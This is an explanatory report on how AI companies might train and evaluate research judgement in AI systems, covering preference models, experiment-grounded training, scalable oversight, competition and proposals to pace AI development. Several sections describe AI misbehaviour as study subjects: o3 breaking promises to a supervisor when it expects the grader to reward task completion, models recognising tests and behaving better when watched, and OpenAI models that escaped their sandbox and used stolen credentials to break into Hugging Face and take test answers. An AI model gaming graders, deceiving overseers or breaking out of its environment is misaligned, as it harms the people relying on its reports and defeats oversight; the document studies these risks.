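The directions researchers choose for their own projects reflect strategic taste more closely than citation counts do, but usable examples are scarce. Trehan and Chopra started with 41 papers and got 80 usable pairs of directions from 19 of them. That is enough for a test but far too few for reinforcement learning, and they did not train a model.

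Their results suggest that instructions alone will not change a model's preferences. They took the cases in which a model had consistently rejected the original researchers' direction and reworded the prompt in four ways, one of which asked the model to predict what those researchers would choose. Models kept 67% to 81% of these preferences on average, depending on the wording.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, needed only 15 comparisons from each of seven researchers in quantum algorithms. Their system scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and then learns how much each researcher cares about each one. In simplified form, a researcher *u* prefers proposal *A* to proposal *B* if

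$$w_u\cdot\big(s(A)-s(B)\big)>0$$

where *s* lists a proposal's scores and *w<sub>u</sub>* the researcher's weights. Suppose *A* scores two points higher on novelty and one point lower on generality. A researcher who weights the two equally prefers *A*, because 2 − 1 is positive. One who gives generality three times the weight of novelty prefers *B*, because 2 − 3 is negative. The full method adds rules for preferences that fixed weights cannot express.

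Fan and colleagues also use evidence that becomes available only after the original decision. During training, a second model receives information about what followed each proposal, including later papers and citations, and rewrites the scoring instructions where the first model made mistakes. For example, if a proposal earned a high novelty score just by claiming to be novel, the new instructions may require evidence. A filter rejects revisions that reveal outcomes, and the finished system uses only information that was available when the proposal was written.

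The system captured different users' opposite preferences over the same pairs of proposals, and its personalized rankings helped users find proposals that they went on to explore. But users may explore a proposal that interests them even if it isn't good, and a model that matches one person's taste will also copy that person's mistakes. *TIGER* (2026) has the related aim of generating ideas that suit an individual researcher's taste.

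### Running the experiments

A company can also run a model's proposals and reward the model for the results. This tests the model's own choices instead of past ones, but every score requires an experiment. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training a model with 486 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. The training takes about 45 hours on a B200, a recent Nvidia processor, and costs roughly $640 at the price the paper uses. A standard reinforcement learning run with 100 updates, 32 research situations per update and 8 proposals per situation needs 25,600 such scores, which would cost more than $16 million.

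The price depends heavily on the kind of research. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 results that had taken 171,862 processor-hours on H100s. Dividing the hours by the number of results in some of their settings gives these averages:

| Type of experiment | Results | H100 hours per result |
|---|---|---|
| Making a finished model run faster | 555 | 16 |
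| Pretraining a model with 100 million parameters | 480 | 18 |
| Teaching mathematics to a model with 1.7 billion parameters | 280 | 37 |
| Reinforcement learning on code, with 7 billion parameters | 149 | 407 |

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on real results. The model proposed ways to improve the training of a small language model, and other software wrote the code and ran it. Each round tested 128 ideas, running each one on eight processors for 25 minutes. Testing all the ideas in a round at once would take 1,024 processors, and the 68 rounds add up to about 29,000 processor-hours.

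The average idea got better, but the best idea in each round did not. At the start, 51 of the 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes: replacing one standard normalization step with another, and averaging saved copies of the model. By the end, 119 were. The model also spent less time thinking, probably because longer thinking led to complicated ideas whose code was more likely to fail, and code that failed received no reward.

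This narrowing happens because the training maximizes the average value of a model's ideas. Suppose one model's ideas are all worth 0.5, while a second model's ideas are worth 0.2, except for one in twenty that is worth 0.9. The first model averages 0.5 and the second 0.235, so the training favours the first. But research usually needs only one good idea, and a team that tests 128 of the second model's ideas has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one worth 0.9.

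Si and colleagues had more success without changing the model. They showed existing models the results of earlier ideas and asked for variations on the good ones and for new ideas. In ten rounds, this search reduced the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the human record was 2.1 minutes. On a second problem, which was to teach mathematics to a small model, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student's result in a Stanford course. Real results can therefore improve a model's proposals while it works on a problem, but because the model itself doesn't change, its judgement on the next problem is no better.

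### Predicting results instead of buying them

Most of the cost disappears if a model can predict an experiment's result well enough for the prediction to serve as the reward. Wang and colleagues found that, across five settings, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when the predictor could read earlier results from the same setting. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models with these results beat the strongest model without them. A company's private logs, which include its failed experiments, may therefore be more valuable for training judgement than the published literature.

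Lin and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol as the predictor, gave it 100 real results, and trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, on its predictions. They paused training three times to run some of the proposals that the predictor rated highest, and added the outcomes to its records. On tasks kept out of training, the trained model's proposals for ordinary language models improved text prediction by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, compared with 0.007 for GPT-6 Sol's own proposals. Before training, the smaller model's proposals had made results worse on average, and 39% of its proposals still did so after training. The experiments and predictions cost about $40,000.

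The pauses were necessary because training exploits the predictor's mistakes. A proposal's real gain *g* equals the predicted gain *ĝ* plus an error:

$$\mathbb{E}[g]=\mathbb{E}[\hat g]+\mathbb{E}[g-\hat g]$$

Training raises the first term on the right without any information about the second. Lin and colleagues compared their method with a version whose predictor never received new results. Early in training, that predictor ranked 72% of pairs of proposals correctly. By the end, its accuracy had fallen to 37%, worse than chance, while the updated predictor's was 61%.

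One of the predictor's mistakes shows how this happened. It wrongly expected a change to the optimizer to help in one setting. In the version without updates, the share of proposals for that setting that included the change rose from 30% to 79%. In the other version, the first batch of real results showed that the change was harmful, and the share fell to 8%. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and a few dozen real experiments were enough to limit the damage.

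Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, analyse the same problem mathematically. Let *J*\* be the best achievable score and *J*(θ<sub>T</sub>) the score after *T* steps of training on predictions. Under standard assumptions,

$$J^{*}-\mathbb{E}[J(\theta_T)]\le\varepsilon(T)+O(B^2)+O(\sigma^2)$$

Here σ measures the predictor's random error and *B* its largest systematic error. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the *B* term does not, so a consistent bias in the predictor limits how good the model is guaranteed to become. Yang and colleagues ran about 10% of the experiments for real and used the results to correct the predictions. Training was three to four times faster than with real experiments alone, and the resulting agents were at least as good.

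These methods are the most promising way to train experimental taste, because the results of real experiments can correct the scores. But like TasteVal, they start from a fixed problem with a score, so they do not train strategic taste. It is also unclear whether companies will pay for enough real experiments to do this at commercial scale.

### When nobody can score the choice

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, is mainly concerned with research into whether advanced AI systems are safe, but it counts choosing research directions among these tasks. Training a model on human approval would not work well, because it would leave the errors that people are least likely to notice. The team sees two alternatives,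 both with unsolved problems.

One approach is to train a model on related tasks that people can check and hope that the skill generalizes, or carries over, to research judgement. For example, a model might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it can then design good new ones. The two tasks seem to need the same understanding of how models behave. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model learns to predict the results of bad tests. And people can't tell whether the skill carried over unless they can reliably judge the new designs.

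Models trained heavily on mathematics and code also write well, which people sometimes cite as evidence that skills carry over from one domain to another. Bowkis and colleagues reply that companies can train writing directly with human feedback, because people can recognize good writing. The evidence from research judgement is mixed. When Tong and colleagues trained their larger judge only on computer science papers, its accuracy across all fields rose by 6.7 points, about half the gain from training on every field. The model trained on language leaderboards did no better than GPT-5 elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.8 nearly matched experts at choosing experiments when it had a score to improve, but wrote poor papers when it did not.

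Bowkis and colleagues propose testing models' research judgement on finished projects that the models have not seen and where the right answers are known. Researchers could train models on different checkable tasks and see which kind of training most improves judgement on those projects. The results might still not apply to research that nobody has done yet.

The other alternative is scalable oversight, a group of methods that help people supervise work they could not judge on their own. Most of them split a hard judgement into easier parts. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue for opposite answers until their disagreement narrows to one point that a person can check.

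A team may have to decide whether to try a change in a large training run after it looked good in small tests. Someone can check whether the code does what the proposal describes, whether the team tuned the baseline with equal care, and how much scores vary between identical runs. Those checks would catch many bad decisions. But someone must still judge how well small tests predict the results of the large run, and experts may disagree about that as much as about the original question. According to Bowkis and colleagues, splitting a judgement is still useful if each part is easier than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of research.

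Putting the parts back together is also difficult, because errors in different pieces of evidence may share a cause. Suppose a change that works looks good in 90% of small tests, and one that doesn't work looks good in 30%. If the tests are independent, ten good results multiply the odds that the change works by 3<sup>10</sup>, or about 59,000. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that makes any change look good, such as a badly tuned baseline, the same results multiply the odds by only about 4. Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing oversight method handles such shared errors satisfactorily. AI-run research may contain more of them, because many copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

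These objections are strongest for safety research, where a wrong judgement could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. They are weaker for most commercial research. A company that wrongly expects a change to make training cheaper will find out when it trains the next model, and can use that result to improve its judgement. So companies may find it easier to train good judgement about making AI more capable than about making it safe.

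### Learning to please the judge

Training with an accurate judge can still give a model the wrong goal. A model that scores highly may be trying to do good research or trying to do whatever the judge rewards, and the two look identical as long as the judge rewards good research. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

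The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards a certain style of code, while users prefer the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. The team then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured how often each used style *f*:

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader likes }f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{grader dislikes }f)$$

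A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap, while one that follows users has a negative gap. The team used training documents because a model that reads about a grader in its instructions may suspect a test. To check the measure, they trained other models, each to please a particular party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the largest gap correctly identified that party.

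The grader gap tended to grow during o3's training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

A further experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not finish its task without the tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often it broke the promise:

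| Stage of o3's training | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task as it did before reading any documents, so those documents did not make it less honest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, which suggests that its honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward.

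Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. It raised the average grader gap in gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open models, from 33 to 86 percentage points. The results do not show how OpenAI's released models behave, since those also go through safety training. The trend in o3 was stronger on some tasks than on others.

None of these experiments involved research taste, but the same problem could arise in a model trained to satisfy a judge of research. The model might learn to propose experiments the judge rates highly, even when it could find better ones. Tests with the same judge would not reveal this. Adding real experimental results, as Lin and colleagues did, would make the scores more accurate. But a model that optimizes only for its score could still earn a high one and then choose badly on questions that nobody will score.

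## Will competition between AI companies solve the evaluation problem?

Companies that would profit from better AI judgement may pay to overcome the obstacles to training it. This argument depends on four premises: that good judgement is worth a great deal to a company, that the company can keep enough of the gain, that more money, data and effort would solve the problem, and that the market rewards the kind of judgement that matters. The argument is fairly strong for commercial research with quick results, weaker for choosing research directions, and weakest for research on making AI safe.

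### What better judgement is worth

In the example of the ten training changes, a researcher who reliably ranked the right one in the top two saved at least 3.5 large runs on average. If each run costs $1 million, that judgement is worth at least $3.5 million, and a large company makes many such choices every year. An AI system with that judgement could help every team at once.

But the company also has substitutes for good judgement. It can run all ten tests, and if computing power becomes half as expensive, good judgement saves half as much money. It can also pay experts. The podcaster Dwarkesh (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who points to the billions of dollars paid to doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and example answers. This gives models some of the experts' judgement on chosen tasks without anyone having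 to work out how to score judgement in general.

Competition makes these substitutes less satisfactory. If two companies have the same chips and staff, but one has agents that need half as much computing power to get the same results, the other has to double its spending on experiments to keep up. Companies therefore have good reason to want AI judgement, though there are limits to what they would give up for it.

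### Who keeps the gain

Leaving risk aside, a company will invest in training judgement if

$$sV-c>A$$

Here *V* is what better judgement is worth to everyone, *s* is the share of that value the company keeps, *c* is the cost of the training, and *A* is the profit from the best other use of the same money. Suppose the training costs $200 million and creates $1 billion of value. A company that keeps 40% of the value makes a profit of $200 million. It will buy chips instead if spending the same money on them would make a profit of $250 million.

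In commercial research, a company that builds a model that judges ideas well can probably keep a large share of the model's value. A good idea about training can often be stated in a sentence, so any employee who changes jobs can take it with them. The model is harder to take, and the company can use it for years without selling access to it.

Companies also hold private records of which experiments worked and which failed. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such records are valuable for training research taste, though even a complete record covers only the experiments that someone chose to run. A newcomer cannot buy these records, and Anthropic guards this kind of knowledge closely. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report included the analysis of what limits its research.

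Companies keep a smaller share of the value of some safety research. A reliable way to tell whether a model is honest would benefit rival companies, their customers and the public. If the company in the example kept only 10% of the $1 billion, it would lose $100 million, even though the work was worth five times its cost.

### Can money buy the missing data?

Money would help to train experimental taste. Lin and colleagues priced the reinforcement learning run at $16 million, only about 0.3% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. If each experiment cost a hundred times as much, which would still be cheap by commercial standards, the run would take about a third of that budget.

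Money is less useful when results take a long time. A company can run a thousand short experiments in parallel, but it may need a year to find out whether a new research direction works, and more processors will not always shorten the wait. A company also starts only a few major directions a year, so it collects examples of good and bad strategic taste slowly.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) makes the more basic objection that the necessary data does not exist for most kinds of work. AI companies have plenty of text that describes work or gives advice about it, but few step-by-step records of people doing it. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing, on chess commentary instead of games. Learning more efficiently doesn't help without relevant data. Programming is an exception because the text programmers write is the work itself.

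Reed also doubts that companies can simulate the missing data. Automated researchers could not tell whether they were succeeding at a task they did not yet understand. For many products, what counts as success depends on what customers want, which nobody knows until customers choose. Reed therefore expects AI to become good at most work only through wide and expensive use in the real economy. AI systems that improved themselves inside a data centre would get better at the company's own tests but not at work outside it.

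This argument is mainly about whether automated AI research would quickly lead to superhuman ability in everything else. It applies less to research taste in AI itself, because companies do AI research every day and can record how it turns out. People can also complete long projects without many earlier examples to learn from, as the engineers behind the first crewed Moon landing did. If AI systems can similarly apply general ability to new problems, they may need fewer examples than Reed assumes.

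Reed sees little sign of this so far. Mechanize, which builds training tasks for AI developers, describes an engineer spending a week on each task to fix a single weakness in a leading model. If skills carried over easily, developers would not need to buy so many separate fixes. But Reed wrote in May 2026, before AI results in mathematics changed many people's expectations.

### Ordinary science needs conceptual work

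Market pressure might improve AI judgement even where data is scarce, because ordinary science requires judgement. For example, repeating the flawed comparisons with AdamW would only have reproduced the exaggerated speedups. Somebody had to suspect that the comparisons were measuring how well each method had been tuned, and questioning what a measurement means is conceptual work. An AI scientist that could not do this would waste its owner's money, so any company that wants to use or sell AI scientists has a reason to make them good at it.

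It is hard to tell whether this has succeeded. When a model points out a flaw in an experiment, a researcher can usually check whether the flaw is real, but can't easily check whether the model has missed others. Suppose that 100 research plans each contain one serious flaw, and a model correctly reports 60 of them. Every report is right, so the model looks excellent, but the other 40 plans go ahead with their flaws. A company could plant known flaws in some plans and count how many the model finds, but those may be easier to spot than flaws nobody has thought of.

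Market pressure also works best on ideas that somebody can eventually test, because customers who can't tell a correct answer from a persuasive one will pay as much for either. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it made predictions that astronomers could check. A definition of honesty in AI systems, or a forecast of how systems much smarter than people would behave, may have no comparable test until somebody has to rely on it. Philosophers have disagreed about similarly abstract questions for centuries.

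### What the results in mathematics show

Mathematics offers the best evidence that AI can develop good judgement without anyone scoring the judgement itself. For more than a year, OpenAI's researchers tested its models on open problems. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes how groundbreaking results began to appear once the company switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Log-perplexity, also called loss, measures how badly a model predicts text:

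$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. OpenAI measures this on its own code. Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 0.76 means the model gives the right token a probability of about 47% on average (as a geometric mean). GPT-4's loss was 0.91, which corresponds to about 40%.

A long proof requires many choices about which approach to try and when to give up on it. Nobody has to score those choices separately, because a mathematician or a computer can check the finished proof. Pachocki also thinks the new abilities emerged from better prediction of text, rather than from work aimed at mathematics. If research taste emerges the same way, companies may never have to solve the evaluation problem to get it.

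But reliable checking also makes poor judgement matter much less. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's attempts to prove a theorem succeeds. In 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is above 99%, and the checker will identify the correct proof. Now suppose one in a thousand research ideas is good, and a judge approves 90% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 5,000 ideas, the judge will approve four or five good ones and about 250 bad ones. Fewer than one in fifty of the approved ideas are good, and the company needs experiments to find out which.

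People also chose the problems. Mathematics has famous open questions that mathematicians already agree are important, but an AI company has no comparable list of research directions. The results show that AI can work through a hard problem someone else chose, but they provide little evidence about strategic taste.

Pachocki expects some of this success to carry over. He argues that AI could conceivably produce a similar surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, because researchers in the field have often missed simple insights for years. He acknowledges that this research relies more on experimentation than mathematics does. Pretraining research is easier to evaluate than some other work because loss gives a clear score, although a gain on a small model may disappear on a large one. OpenAI attributes most of its steep improvement in pretraining during 2026 to long-term research and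 investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the company's most recent models.

### Doing well on the wrong test

Competition may reward companies for doing well on a proxy. For years, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, was a standard way to compare language models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93% without cheating. Reed notes that on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

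In July 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, cheated on a test of their hacking abilities to get a good score. They broke out of their isolated environment, reached the open internet, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They stole the test answers from there, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

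The market corrects some of these mistakes. If a coding agent passes its tests but writes software that does not work, customers will notice and may switch to a rival. Companies therefore have strong reasons to fix proxies whose failures soon become visible. They have less reason to fix a proxy that misleads every company in the same way. If all the leading companies choose research directions that raise the same index, none of them loses customers to a rival that explored a better direction.

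### Why capability research may come first

Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automation will favour research that makes AI more capable over alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Capability research often has a clear score. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the SWE-bench programming test, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Alignment research deals with properties such as honesty and willingness to accept correction, which are hard to define and therefore hard to score.

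Lermen also argues that models cannot fake high capability. The theft of the test answers from Hugging Face is a counterexample, but faking good behaviour is probably easier, because a model can behave well whenever it recognizes a test. Given one transcript from a test and one from ordinary use, Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell which was which about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers found signs in the model's internal activity that it recognized the test in 29% of transcripts, although it mentioned this in only about 1%. When they suppressed that activity, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

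Even if AI speeds up both kinds of research, alignment can fall behind. Suppose agents become ten times faster at the parts of research that are easy to check, and no faster at the rest. If those parts make up 90% of capability research and 50% of alignment research, Amdahl's law gives

$$\frac{1}{0.1+0.9/10}\approx 5.3\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{0.5+0.5/10}\approx 1.8$$

Alignment research would move almost twice as fast as before, but capability research would move nearly three times as fast as alignment research. The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

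The main reply is that alignment research and capabilities research need many of the same skills. Much of alignment research is ordinary experimental science, such as measuring how often a model cheats and testing ways to reduce it. A researcher who knows when to distrust a baseline in one field will probably know when to in the other. Companies also have commercial reasons to do some alignment research, because customers do not want agents that cheat or break into other companies' computers.

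Agents that could do this experimental work well could then help with the parts of alignment that are harder to judge. For example, they could train a model on easy questions, check whether it also answers moderately hard ones correctly, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on questions that nobody can check. This could fail if the model has learned to give answers that people find convincing, because those answers may be correct on the easy and moderate questions but wrong on the hardest.

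There is little evidence on whether the skills carry over, and it is not encouraging. Claude Opus 5 roughly matched the best human experts in TasteVal, but did about as well as guessing on TASTE, whose proposals were all about AI safety. Because TASTE measures only agreement with experts, the comparison doesn't prove that the model's judgement about safety is worse. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to make it safe to accelerate pretraining as much as possible.

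The volume of work also makes evaluation harder. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time would read about 100 million words a day, or roughly one ten-thousandth of the output. They would need AI systems to summarize and check the rest, and building an AI system that people can trust with that job is itself a goal of alignment research.

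### Could the companies slow down?

If capability research is likely to move faster than alignment research, slowing it down would give alignment research more time. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face break-in, when it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its security and monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company reported great cost and delays to its research. It moved safety and alignment work to its new, more secure systems first, so the restrictions may have held back capability research more than safety and alignment work.

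Restricting one model does not necessarily reduce total research. On August 7, OpenAI further restricted its Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power that Astra-class models used for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. Other models used 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the fall, as OpenAI reported in September. These figures imply the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers quickly found other uses for the chips, so a lasting slowdown would have to limit computing power or progress across a whole company.

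A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Racing then gets a company 4 points instead of 3 if its rival slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. Each company therefore does better by racing, even though both would be better off if both slowed down.

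In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 staff at the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They described each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

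The signatories were a small part of the workforce, though they included many senior people. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026), by thezvi, reports that by that evening about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. The signatories also disagreed about what should happen next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, and that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult.

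By September Pachocki was arguing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do more safety and security work. On November 30 its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, common limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The main condition for the first limit would be that people can still monitor the models.

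An agreement of this kind needs a measure of capability that companies can compare and cannot easily manipulate, so it runs into the evaluation problem again. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity alongside other tests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 that companies can greatly improve a model through reinforcement learning without changing its loss in pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

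| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that limiting only pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue high scores when the rewards are flawed. He would combine several measures, including tests of whether models can evade monitoring, outside auditors based at the companies, and a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor.

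Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* presents the difference as a sign of competitive pressure. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. According to Amodei, no security incident prompted the delay, so companies do sometimes slow down as a precaution. But none of these pauses has lasted more than a few months, and the companies themselves decided when to end them.

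### What this means for outside funders

If companies will soon solve the evaluation problem anyway, a charity or government agency gains little by paying for the same work. The chance that its grant makes the difference is roughly

$$(1-q)\,d$$

where *q* is the probability that companies will solve the problem in time without help, and *d* is the probability that the grant leads to a solution if they would not. If *d* is 5% and *q* is 90%, the grant has a 0.5% chance of making the difference. If *q* is only 30%, the chance is 3.5%, or seven times as high.

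*q* is probably high for experiments with a clear score, because companies can keep most of the profit from better choices. It is probably much lower for judging safety research that no experiment can settle soon. A funder could pay experienced researchers to compare safety proposals, collect records of failed safety experiments, or build tests with planted flaws. Companies have less reason to do this work for everyone's benefit, and outsiders need it to check the companies' claims.

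Getting a solution a year earlier can also be worth paying for if companies would make important decisions during that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Suppose it succeeds, but nobody can reliably judge AI-run safety research until March 2029. For a year, the company might rely on safety work that nobody could properly evaluate. A grant that brought the evaluation method forward by a year would remove that gap. If the automated researcher did not arrive until 2032, the same grant would achieve much less.

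A grant can also fail to shorten the gap between building an automated researcher and being able to judge its safety work. A general method for training research taste, for example, might bring both forward by a year. Funders who want to shorten the gap should therefore prefer work that helps people judge safety research without making AI much better at capability research.

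## Could human-led research or sheer scale reach advanced AI first?

AI companies may not need to solve the evaluation problem to reach advanced AI. People could keep choosing research directions while agents do most of the work, or agents with mediocre judgement could run so many experiments that some succeed. Either approach might produce an AI system that can build a better successor on its own before anyone trains a model to have an expert's research taste.

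| Route | Who chooses the research | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Human-led research | Experienced people | Agents that carry out instructions reliably |
| Scaled-up research | AI with mediocre judgement | Cheap experiments that show which ideas work |
| Automated AI researchers with expert judgement | AI | Training that produces research taste |

A company can change its approach along the way. Human-led research may well produce the first automated AI researcher with expert judgement, after which people would no longer need to lead the research.

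### Who expects which route

Nathan Lambert, a language model researcher, expects human-led research to last for some years. In *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, April 2025), he predicted that people and AI would do research "hand-in-hand". He argued that companies are so short of computing power that they are unlikely to let AI systems freely use billions of dollars' worth of it for research.

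In his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark came closer to predicting scaled-up research. He gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a leading model would be able to train its own successor without human involvement, and a 30% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. He thinks even relatively uncreative AI could keep improving itself, though more slowly than AI with original ideas.

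OpenAI's plan to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 depends most on expert judgement, because that system would choose its own research questions. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Clark, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped write the paper. But these extrapolations concern how long a project AI can complete, so they don't show whether it could choose projects worth doing.

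### What it costs to wait for people

Suppose agents make 80% of the work 100 times faster, while the other 20%, the decisions people make, takes as long as before. By Amdahl's law, the whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.2+0.8/100}\approx 4.8$$

Infinitely fast agents would only raise this to 5. Helping people decide twice as fast would raise it to 9.3, so a company that keeps people in charge gains more from giving them better tools than from making its agents faster.

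Still, if advanced AI is ten years away at the old pace, a 4.8-fold speedup would let human-led research reach it in about 2.1 years. An automated researcher would have to appear before then to reach it first. If one appeared after a year and worked at 20 times the old pace, it would finish the remaining work in about three months.

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), Lambert applies Amdahl's law to agents working in parallel. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some can use 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Progress would then depend on the intuition of the few best researchers and how long experiments take.

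Agents do sometimes repeat themselves in this way, as the model trained by Si and colleagues did. But that model was rewarded for the average quality of its ideas, and a company could reward variety instead.

### How much judgement can experiments replace?

An illustrative example shows when a large number of experiments can make up for poor judgement. A company has 100 ideas whose true quality follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and a judge scores each one. The scores and the true quality are jointly normal with correlation *r*, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. The judge then puts two random ideas in the right order with probability

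$$P=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A judge that is right 60% of the time, the best model's score on TASTE, has an *r* of 0.31, while one that is right 77% of the time, the human score, has an *r* of 0.75. These scores are used only as example accuracies, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether the researchers who set TASTE's answers were right.

On average, the highest of 100 scores is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the true quality of the idea with that score is 2.5*r* standard deviations above the mean. The table shows the average gain over a random idea, in standard deviations, for three ways of choosing an idea.

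| Method | Weaker judge (*r* = 0.31) | Stronger judge (*r* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the judge's favourite | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Test the judge's ten favourites with experiments that reveal true quality | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Test the ten with experiments whose results correlate with true quality at only 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Without experiments, the weaker judge would need about a billion ideas to match the stronger judge's gain of 1.9, which would cost $10 million even at one cent per idea. With ten accurate experiments, the weaker judge does slightly better than the stronger judge does with none, though testing ten ideas chosen at random would already gain 1.5.

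Cheap, informative experiments can therefore replace much of a company's need for taste. Lin and colleagues estimated that training one small model costs roughly $640, so ten such experiments would cost about $6,400. Ten experiments that each require a $1 million run would cost $10 million. Misleading experiments are a poor substitute for taste, however cheap they are. In the last row of the table, the stronger judge would have done better to ignore the results and choose its original favourite.

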